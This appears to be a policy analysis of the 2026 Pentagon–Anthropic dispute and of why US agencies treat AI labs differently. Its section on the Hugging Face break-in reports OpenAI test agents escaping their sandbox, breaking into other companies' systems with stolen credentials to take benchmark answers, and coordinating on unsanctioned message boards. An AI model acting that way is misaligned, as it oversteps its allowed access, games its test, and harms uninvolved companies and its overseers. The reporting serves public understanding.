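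*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had originally planned to finish by the end of August. The article puts the delay at about two months, but the dates suggest it was closer to one.

The article attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. The best known was Palantir's Maven, where Claude sorted and analysed intelligence. Michael said in September that all the Palantir work, including Maven, had moved "months ago". If so, the last systems to change were less prominent.

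Replacing Claude was slow for several reasons. Much of the Department's use of Claude was inside other companies' software, so Palantir and others had to alter their products. Developers who build on a language model adjust their instructions and checks to how it behaves, and have to repeat much of that work for a new one. The replacement models also needed approval for use on classified networks, and most of their makers received it only in May. The Department also tests each model before putting it into use. It was making the change during a war, when a failure could have left analysts without a tool they relied on.

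Contractors had trouble working out what to remove. The technology trade associations that supported Anthropic told Judge Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis" and had no clear guidance on products built partly with Claude's help. Even after a contractor cancels its Claude subscription, code that Claude helped write may still be running in a product it sells to the military.

The months of work support Michael's view that the Pentagon should not have depended on one model. The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September had little immediate effect on the Department's own systems because most of the classified work had already moved. A win for Anthropic before the full court would not require the Department to buy Claude again. It would mainly let the company compete for Pentagon work and serve as a subcontractor on it again.

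Michael said that the transition had "been great". An unnamed official who spoke to Vincent was less satisfied with the Department's AI tools, saying that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, which could not yet build agents or work inside an inbox. Those gaps would have slowed any model, so the comparison does not show that the Department lost much by giving up Claude.

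### What it cost Anthropic

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's measures. According to Anthropic's evidence in the district court, they expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about what might happen to them if they were associated with the company. Investors raised similar concerns.

Defence companies reacted fastest. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that several began telling employees to stop using Claude within days of Hegseth's announcement. Alexander Harstrick, whose firm J2 Ventures invests in defence start-ups, said ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. He explained that companies with large defence contracts were "very strict in their interpretation" of the requirements.

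Harstrick said those ten companies had stopped using Claude for defence work only, which is roughly what Section 4713 requires. A more cautious company might drop the model altogether, because running one AI system for the Pentagon and another for everyone else is expensive, and the company could lose a contract if it made a mistake. A designation limited to one department's work can therefore also reduce sales to customers who have nothing to do with the military.

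Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department by 50 to 100 percent, and put its total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered no evidence against these figures, but Anthropic was seeking an injunction and had to show that it would suffer serious harm. The figures also assumed that Anthropic could do no business with any federal agency or defence contractor. The injunction kept that from lasting beyond the first month, so nobody can check the estimate against actual losses.

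Anthropic's valuation rose during the lawsuit, but Judge Lin pointed out that her injunction was blocking most of the measures at the time. The increase therefore does not show that the measures would not have harmed the company.

Even without the injunction, growth would be a poor measure of the damage, because the designation's effect is the difference between the revenue Anthropic earned and what it would have earned otherwise. Demand for AI was rising quickly in 2026. If the company would have tripled its sales without the dispute but only doubled them with it, it would have lost a third of its potential revenue. The dispute also brought Anthropic some customers, as the D.C. Circuit noted in April, and their spending would hide part of what it lost elsewhere.

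The growth is still evidence against the most alarming predictions. Judge Lin wrote that the full set of measures threatened to "cripple" Anthropic. The measures that survived plainly have not crippled it, which is consistent with her view and lends some support to the D.C. Circuit's description of the harm from the Section 4713 designation alone as "relatively contained".

Anthropic continued to treat the government as a business risk after the Pentagon had finished removing Claude. The prospectus for its planned public share sale warns that the government's actions and attitudes towards the company could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) also lists the Pentagon among the risk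 factors. Companies list many risks in a prospectus because investors may sue over an omission, and Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought investors should know about the dispute, but gives little idea of how much money is at stake.

### Mythos and the work that continued

Civilian and intelligence officials had begun working with Anthropic again within about six weeks of the President's order, largely because of its Mythos model. On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused a stay, the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity.

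Anthropic told the district court that it had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos. It later gave government partners access. It also committed what it called substantial resources to securing critical software, "at no cost to national security customers". The company said it was in frequent contact with several agencies about how to use the model. After the White House meeting of 17 April, it called the discussions "productive and constructive".

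Press reports from about the same time said that NASA and the NSA had started to deploy Mythos. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services after the President's order, but the March injunction had left it free to restore that access.

The NSA's use of the model is harder to explain, because the agency belongs to the Department of War and the Section 4713 designation was in force throughout. The use may still have been lawful. In April the Department was within the 180 days it had set for removing Anthropic's products, although that period was meant for phasing out old uses rather than starting new ones. The statute also concerns procurement, so it might not apply if the NSA received Mythos for free. And the designation gives the Department the power to exclude Anthropic from a purchase, but officials might choose not to use that power in a particular case.

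Even with these explanations, the NSA's decision is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. An intelligence agency that thought a company might hide something harmful in its next model would be taking a risk by installing that company's newest one. It could reduce the risk by running Mythos on an isolated network and having people check every flaw it reported. Commanders who rely on a model during an operation have much less time for such checks, so the Department could reasonably accept Anthropic's help with cybersecurity and refuse it in combat. But Hegseth's designation and the order to clear "all DoW systems" did not distinguish between these uses.

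According to an October report, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. If that applied to the whole Department, the NSA had also stopped using Mythos. Elsewhere in the government, cooperation with Anthropic grew during the summer, including work on the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the June export controls. Anthropic also had a part in the White House plans for testing models.

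### "We trust Anthropic"

In early September two senior officials publicly disagreed about Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios at a G20 meeting on innovation, "We trust Anthropic." Asked whether he trusted Amodei, he said yes and added, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." The next day, 3 September, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Department "and for the Defense Industrial Base". Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, concluded that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company.

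Michael's statement was right about the law, because Judge Lin's decision a week earlier had set aside only the Section 3252 designation. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* wrongly presented the statement as a contradiction of that decision. His phrase "for the Defense Industrial Base" was less careful, because a worried contractor could easily read it as a ban on using Claude for other customers too.

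Lutnick did not say what Anthropic had been asked to do. He may have meant the security improvements that followed the export controls, since his department handles most such controls. Anthropic was still refusing the "any lawful use" clause, so he cannot have meant that. According to Curi, personality differences under Amodei's leadership had made the conflict worse, and the company had been giving another co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in its dealings with the White House.

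The government can legally hold both positions because a Commerce Secretary has no power to lift a Pentagon designation. The two departments also need different things from a lab, so a company could be reliable for Commerce but unsuitable for the Pentagon. Commerce wants a lab to share models for testing and follow export rules, while the Pentagon wants a model that will carry out every lawful task in a war.

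Whether the positions contradict each other depends on why the Pentagon distrusts Anthropic. If it objects to refusals that the company openly trains into Claude, Lutnick's remark doesn't address the objection, because a company can be honest about a product the military doesn't want. But the government's lawyers had told Judge Lin in July that Anthropic might secretly poison a future model. Lutnick and Michael could not both be right about that, because it is a claim about the company's honesty. It should also worry any department that runs the company's software or relies on it to protect critical infrastructure.

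The President could have settled the matter by telling Hegseth to withdraw the designation or telling other officials to avoid Anthropic, but by November he had not publicly done either. A civilian agency could therefore take Lutnick's remark as encouragement to buy from Anthropic, while a company bidding for Pentagon work still had to keep Claude out of its bid.

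## Why some labs are treated as partners and others as risks

The split between the Commerce Department and the Pentagon over Anthropic is one of several differences in how the government treats the labs. At least six explanations could account for them. Each makes a prediction that could turn out to be false:

1. **Security record:** agencies restrict a lab whose models or systems cause serious security failures.
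2. **Foreign control:** agencies restrict a lab that a hostile government could control.
3. **Terms:** agencies restrict a lab that refuses their conditions.
4. **Criticism:** agencies restrict a lab that attacks government policy in public.
5. **Political ties:** agencies favour a lab whose leaders support the President or give money to his causes.
6. **Replaceability:** agencies put up with more from a lab whose product they cannot easily replace.

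The table compares these predictions with the treatment of five labs. Anthropic appears twice because the Pentagon and other agencies treated it differently.

| Explanation | Anthropic at the Pentagon | Anthropic elsewhere | OpenAI | Google | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security record | Does not fit | Mixed | Does not fit | Unclear | Does not fit | Fits |
| Foreign control | Does not fit | Mixed | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
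| Terms | Fits | Mixed | Fits | Mixed | Fits | Not tested |
| Criticism | Fits | Mixed | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Not tested |
| Political ties | Fits | Mixed | Fits | Unclear | Mixed | Not tested |
| Replaceability | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Mixed | Fits |

"Fits" means only that the treatment matches the prediction, which doesn't show what caused it. Most entries for Anthropic elsewhere are mixed because civilian agencies dropped Claude in February and some were working with the company again by April.

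### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are the hardest test for the security explanation. In July the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. It had made both models less likely to refuse cyber tasks so that it could measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet access and could fetch software only through an intermediary program.

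OpenAI (2026) described how the models got out:

1. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the intermediary program.
2. They moved through OpenAI's research environment, gaining wider permissions, until they reached a computer with internet access.
3. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test.
4. They used stolen login details and more unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and took test solutions from its database.

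Nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack another company. OpenAI called them "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that they carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. In an independent investigation, the evaluator METR counted about 1,200 agents using an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly verified case of AI models carrying out an entire break-in of an uninvolved company's systems on their own.

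OpenAI says its security team found the unusual activity internally, but people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company did not notice it until after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the security team found the activity late. Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack by the time the two companies' teams spoke.

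According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), OpenAI's agents also entered four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, using exposed login details, and one of the victims was a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. In August, OpenAI published a technical report in which it traced the agents' behaviour back to May and blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security (Otto, *OpenAI*, 2026).

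### Other incidents and late disclosures

In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

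OpenAI was also slow to disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site and used it as a message board. It confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

American government websites were affected too, though much less seriously. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had visited two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and used Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It found they had read only public information. The same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The department found no sign of any effect. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments but could not clearly trace all of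 it to OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

Other labs besides OpenAI had such problems. The Nightly's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing* (2026) reports that the hacks happened because of an error over internet access. In August Meta became the third large lab to disclose a breach of this kind, according to Nolan (2026). Anthropic's incidents became public almost five months after the designation, so they cannot have been a reason for it.

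### What the federal government did about OpenAI

In the White House's first public response to OpenAI's "rogue" AI incident, an official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026).

Congress did more, mostly by asking questions and proposing laws:

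- **New powers:** Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". Another bipartisan House bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.
- **Testing:** Senator Mark Warner had proposed compulsory testing by the NSA shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, and cited the incident as a reason for it. In October Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require safety standards and independent tests, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.
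- **Requests for information:** On 31 July the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat asked Sam Altman for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Representative Greg Casar asked for the agents' logs, and his follow-up letter, published by Casar's office, calls OpenAI's reply of 31 August "insufficient".
- **A Senate inquiry:** In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation and demanded internal communications by 1 October, as Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports. Hawley accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its technical report.

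The agencies that buy from OpenAI kept buying after the incidents. By November 2026, no federal agency had publicly suspended or changed an OpenAI contract because of them, made further purchases depend on a new test, or designated the company a supply chain risk. No agency had publicly acted on the Australian breach either. Agencies may have made demands in private, and the White House's secret testing framework could contain some, but the framework is voluntary.

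Some agencies gained access to one of the models involved. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began, and to federal customers a day later. The Department of Health and Human Services received the model, including its Sol version, for all staff in late July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). On 23 July, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman responded to the incident by warning AI developers with weak security practices, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". He did not name OpenAI, and the company kept its authorisation.

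GSA, which runs FedRAMP, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform within hours of the President's order in February. Anthropic had caused no known breach at that point. An official rule that based a lab's standing mainly on its security record would have produced the opposite pattern.

Security does influence some decisions. In June, officials imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which shows they were willing to use strong powers against a lab over a model. A general reluctance to interfere is therefore a weaker explanation for why they took no public measure against OpenAI a month later.

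Some states acted more quickly than federal agencies. In July, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

### Grok's failures and xAI's contracts

xAI's best-known failures involve its chatbot Grok on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission. That July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and blamed a faulty update. In January 2026 users were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children.

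In May 2025, someone with access to xAI's systems quietly changed how its product behaved, which resembles what Emil Michael later feared from Anthropic. But the change affected written instructions on a public service, which xAI could correct quickly, and not the weights of a model on a classified network.

Federal agencies responded differently to Grok's posts about Hitler. The Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI on 14 July 2025, six days after the posts, and Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the agreement in a September letter to Hegseth. Wired reported in August that GSA had dropped a planned purchasing deal with xAI after the posts, and that the White House then told it to put Grok back on the list. GSA signed the deal in September.

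The sexualised images also had little effect on federal purchasing. Hegseth announced on 12 January 2026 that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks, while regulators abroad were opening investigations. The next day the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of such images sue the people responsible. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that officials at several agencies had raised concerns about Grok's safety and reliability. xAI reached its agreement for classified use on 23 February. No agency publicly ended a contract over any of these failures.

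Career officials seem to have cared about Grok's record, judging by GSA's hesitation and the warnings in February. Their concerns delayed one deal by a few weeks but didn't stop any. If the reports are right, people with more authority overruled them, perhaps because they valued competition among suppliers or because of Elon Musk's connections.

### Accidents and refusals

The government can answer that these failures are a different kind of risk from Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face and has good commercial reasons to prevent another attack, whereas Anthropic chose its limits and meant to keep them. OpenAI's agents also did their damage in a test with some safeguards reduced or turned off, which is not how a federal customer would normally use the model.

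Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the access was unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not expect charges under the present law. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, argued that a company can no longer plead ignorance after its AI agents have gained unauthorised access several times. Both spoke to Johnson (2026) for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*.

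The Pentagon's policy also treated the two risks differently before any of these incidents. In his January memorandum, Hegseth tolerated imperfect alignment but not suppliers' usage limits. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request is evidence that the Pentagon's dislike of refusals was not just an excuse to attack Anthropic.

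Refusals can also cause harm. The House subcommittee points out in its letter that safety guardrails can stop defenders from using a model to investigate an attack. During the July incident, Hugging Face relied on open-source models, which it could run itself, to work out what the agents had done.

The government's reply shows that the risks are different, but not that refusal is the greater one. An officer can see that a model has refused and turn to another tool. An agent that breaks into other systems to finish its task may give no warning, and OpenAI seems to have missed the behaviour for days. Government lawyers defended the designation by pointing to opaque models and hidden faults, but those concerns apply at least as well to an agent that behaves unexpectedly as to a model that openly refuses.

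Motive does not matter under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of Section 4713, so the government cannot easily defend the difference in treatment by saying that OpenAI meant well. It could argue that the majority's reading covers deliberate design choices and that nobody at OpenAI designed the attack. That argument is reasonable, at least for the agents' own actions.

It is weaker on what the incident revealed about OpenAI's defences. The agents used a flaw that nobody had noticed to cross the company's research environment. A foreign intelligence service with similar skills might do the same and tamper with a model before delivery. Both statutes cover that kind of risk, even when the supplier is honest. The agents started inside the company's network, so it is uncertain whether an outsider could have reached OpenAI's training systems this way, but an agency concerned mainly with sabotage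 would still want to find out.

Late disclosure also affects trust, which the Department's lawyers said was the central issue with Anthropic. A company that takes months to tell a friendly government about a break-in gives its customers a concrete reason to worry about its candour. Anthropic, by contrast, had told the Department exactly what it would not allow.

An agency could respond to accidents with tougher tests and mandatory incident reporting, but no agency is publicly known to have required OpenAI to report incidents.

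### DeepSeek and foreign control

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, is the clearest case of foreign control. Its privacy policy said it stored users' data in China, where the state can compel companies to help its intelligence services. DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. Within days the Navy had told its personnel not to use it, and the Pentagon and NASA were blocking access. Commerce Department bureaus later banned it from government devices. The defence policy act passed in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems and remove any already there.

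Concern about China's power over DeepSeek and its data explains agencies' bans better than the company's poor security record does. In September 2025 CAISI found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Agencies had begun their bans eight months earlier, so that finding cannot have caused them.

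DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an agency could run a copy on its own computers without sending any data to China. The copy could still contain hidden faults, which gives a cautious agency a reason to avoid it.

American officials also accuse Chinese groups of stealing from American labs. In April 2026 Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were extracting American AI technology on an industrial scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The accusation gives officials another reason to distrust Chinese labs, and makes it harder to tell how much of that distrust is due to foreign control and how much to the labs' conduct.

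Foreign control is probably enough by itself to keep a lab out of sensitive federal work. It doesn't explain why the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a risk, because nobody in the government claimed that a foreign state controlled the company. Anthropic received the formal label, but no agency has publicly designated the Chinese lab DeepSeek under either supply chain statute. This difference is weak evidence that officials feared Anthropic more, because DeepSeek was not a Pentagon supplier and agencies could simply block it.

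### Google's departure from Maven and its return

Google refused military work on principle eight years before Anthropic did, and it suffered much less. In 2017 it began helping the Pentagon's Project Maven analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, which ended the following year. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with those principles.

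Officials were annoyed with Google, and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 2019 that the company's work in China indirectly helped the Chinese military. President Trump met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the same month and said afterwards that Pichai was committed to the American military. The Pentagon already had the power now in Section 3252 but did not use it against Google.

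Google gradually returned to military work. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil when that platform opened in December 2025, and classified work followed in May 2026.

Google's history shows that a President and the Pentagon can respond to a refusal by finding another supplier. It also shows that a lab can regain its standing by changing its policy, although Google had some catching up to do with companies that had kept good relations with the Pentagon.

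The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect. Google finished its contract and left, so the Pentagon did not have to keep using a product whose limits it disliked. Maven was an early project, and the military did not yet depend on Google's AI in a war. Google's refusal in 2018 also broke no general policy, while an exception for Anthropic in 2026 would have undermined Hegseth's new requirement of "any lawful use". The officials had also changed by then, though the President was the same.

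### Terms, criticism and political ties

The three American labs still working with the Pentagon all accepted the term that Anthropic refused. Shortly after OpenAI announced its deal, Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary at the State Department, said the contract rested on "all lawful use" (quoted in Reason, 2026). Acceptance of terms is the only one of the six explanations that matches how the Pentagon treated every American lab in 2026.

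Whether a lab accepted the clause explains less about how it was treated outside the Pentagon. Anthropic still had not accepted it when White House officials began discussing Mythos with the company, or when Lutnick said he trusted it. Accepting terms may still have mattered there, if each department cared about its own.

Criticism alone does not predict how a lab is treated. In June 2025, Musk attacked Trump's budget bill and then Trump personally, in much harsher language than Amodei's, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. xAI still kept its access, and the Pentagon announced its agreement with the company the following month. OpenAI publicly disagreed with Anthropic's designation while defending its own deal, Bloomberg Government reports. Altman had also told the Pentagon that the label would have a chilling effect, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s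 Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), but OpenAI kept its access too.

These examples are consistent with a narrower claim, that the Pentagon punishes suppliers that criticise its demands while resisting them. Musk's quarrel was about the budget and personal grievances, and Altman objected after offering the Pentagon what it wanted. Only Anthropic criticised the Pentagon's terms while refusing to sign them.

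Political ties may also explain some of the difference in treatment, but the evidence is indirect. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said it seemed that the Pentagon "just does not like Anthropic's general political vibe", but he was not speaking as a participant in the decision. OpenAI's president had given heavily to Trump's main super PAC, and Musk had spent more than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans win in 2024. Anthropic's leaders had no comparable record of support. Trump's posts about a "radical left" company suggest that politics at least influenced the tone.

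xAI won its Pentagon agreement when relations between Musk and Trump were at their worst. Anthropic became a Pentagon supplier in the same month, although its leaders had kept their distance from Trump. If the Pentagon had required political loyalty, neither company should have received an award. Loyalty may have become more important later, or mattered only once a dispute had begun.

A lab can also strengthen its ties to the government by hiring former officials. OpenAI hired former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he left the Pentagon (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*). Driscoll will work on uses of AI in national security. OpenAI had already held its classified contract for eight months when it hired him, so his appointment may help the company keep that work but cannot explain how it won the contract.

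### How hard a lab is to replace

Being hard to replace is not enough to protect a lab. In February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model in regular use on classified networks, and Hegseth still designated Anthropic a security risk.

The timing suggests that the availability of other models may also have mattered. xAI signed its agreement for classified use the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, and Altman began talks with the Pentagon the day after the ultimatum. By the deadline, the Department had one replacement under contract and was close to signing another. Replacing Claude still took until the autumn, but officials knew they would not be left permanently without a model. They might have been more patient in 2025, when they had fewer alternatives.

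Replaceability fits other cases better. Officials returned to Anthropic when Mythos offered cybersecurity skills they wanted. After Musk quarreled with Trump, the administration reviewed SpaceX's federal contracts and concluded that it could not cancel most of them because the Pentagon and NASA needed the company's rockets, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025. Musk's AI company, xAI, was then separate from SpaceX and had a replaceable chatbot, so SpaceX's importance protected xAI only indirectly, if at all.

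The same reasoning may explain why the Pentagon took no public action against OpenAI in July. It was moving classified work away from Claude and needed OpenAI's models to take over that work. Cutting off a second large lab in the same year would have left it with fewer choices during a war. If the Pentagon held back because it depended on OpenAI, its lack of public action is poor evidence that officials thought the incidents unimportant.

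Another possibility is that the administration disliked strong measures against AI companies in general. In October Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, warned against overregulation and asked for more cooperation with industry (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). This fits the mild response to OpenAI, but the administration had shown no such restraint with Anthropic.

### Explanations that six cases cannot separate

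Four of the explanations fail as general rules. A bad security record is not enough for agencies to treat a lab as a risk, since they kept working with OpenAI and xAI despite serious failures. Foreign control is not necessary, since the Pentagon designated an American company a security risk. Public criticism is not enough either, as Musk's case shows, and being hard to replace did not prevent Anthropic's designation. Each may still affect a lab's treatment when combined with other factors.

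The effects of refusal, criticism and political distance are much harder to separate at the Pentagon. Within the same few weeks, Anthropic refused the clause, criticised the Department's demands in public and had few allies in the administration. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the clause, did not campaign against it and had warmer relations with the President by early 2026. Any of these three differences could therefore explain why the Pentagon treated Anthropic differently.

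Two kinds of lab would help separate the effect of refusing the contract clause from the effect of a lab's relations with the administration: one that signed the clause but kept attacking the Pentagon's policy on military AI, and one that refused it quietly and had leaders close to the President. No lab is publicly known to fit either description. The known cases probably overstate how often refusal leads to a public fight, because a company that refused in private and lost only a contract might never appear in the news.

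There are also few cases for the number of explanations. Even if each of the six explanations could only be true or false of a case, there would be 64 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The cases are not independent either. Two concern the same company, the same few officials made many of the decisions, and OpenAI's position at the Pentagon improved because Anthropic's collapsed. One new dispute with another lab could change the comparison considerably.
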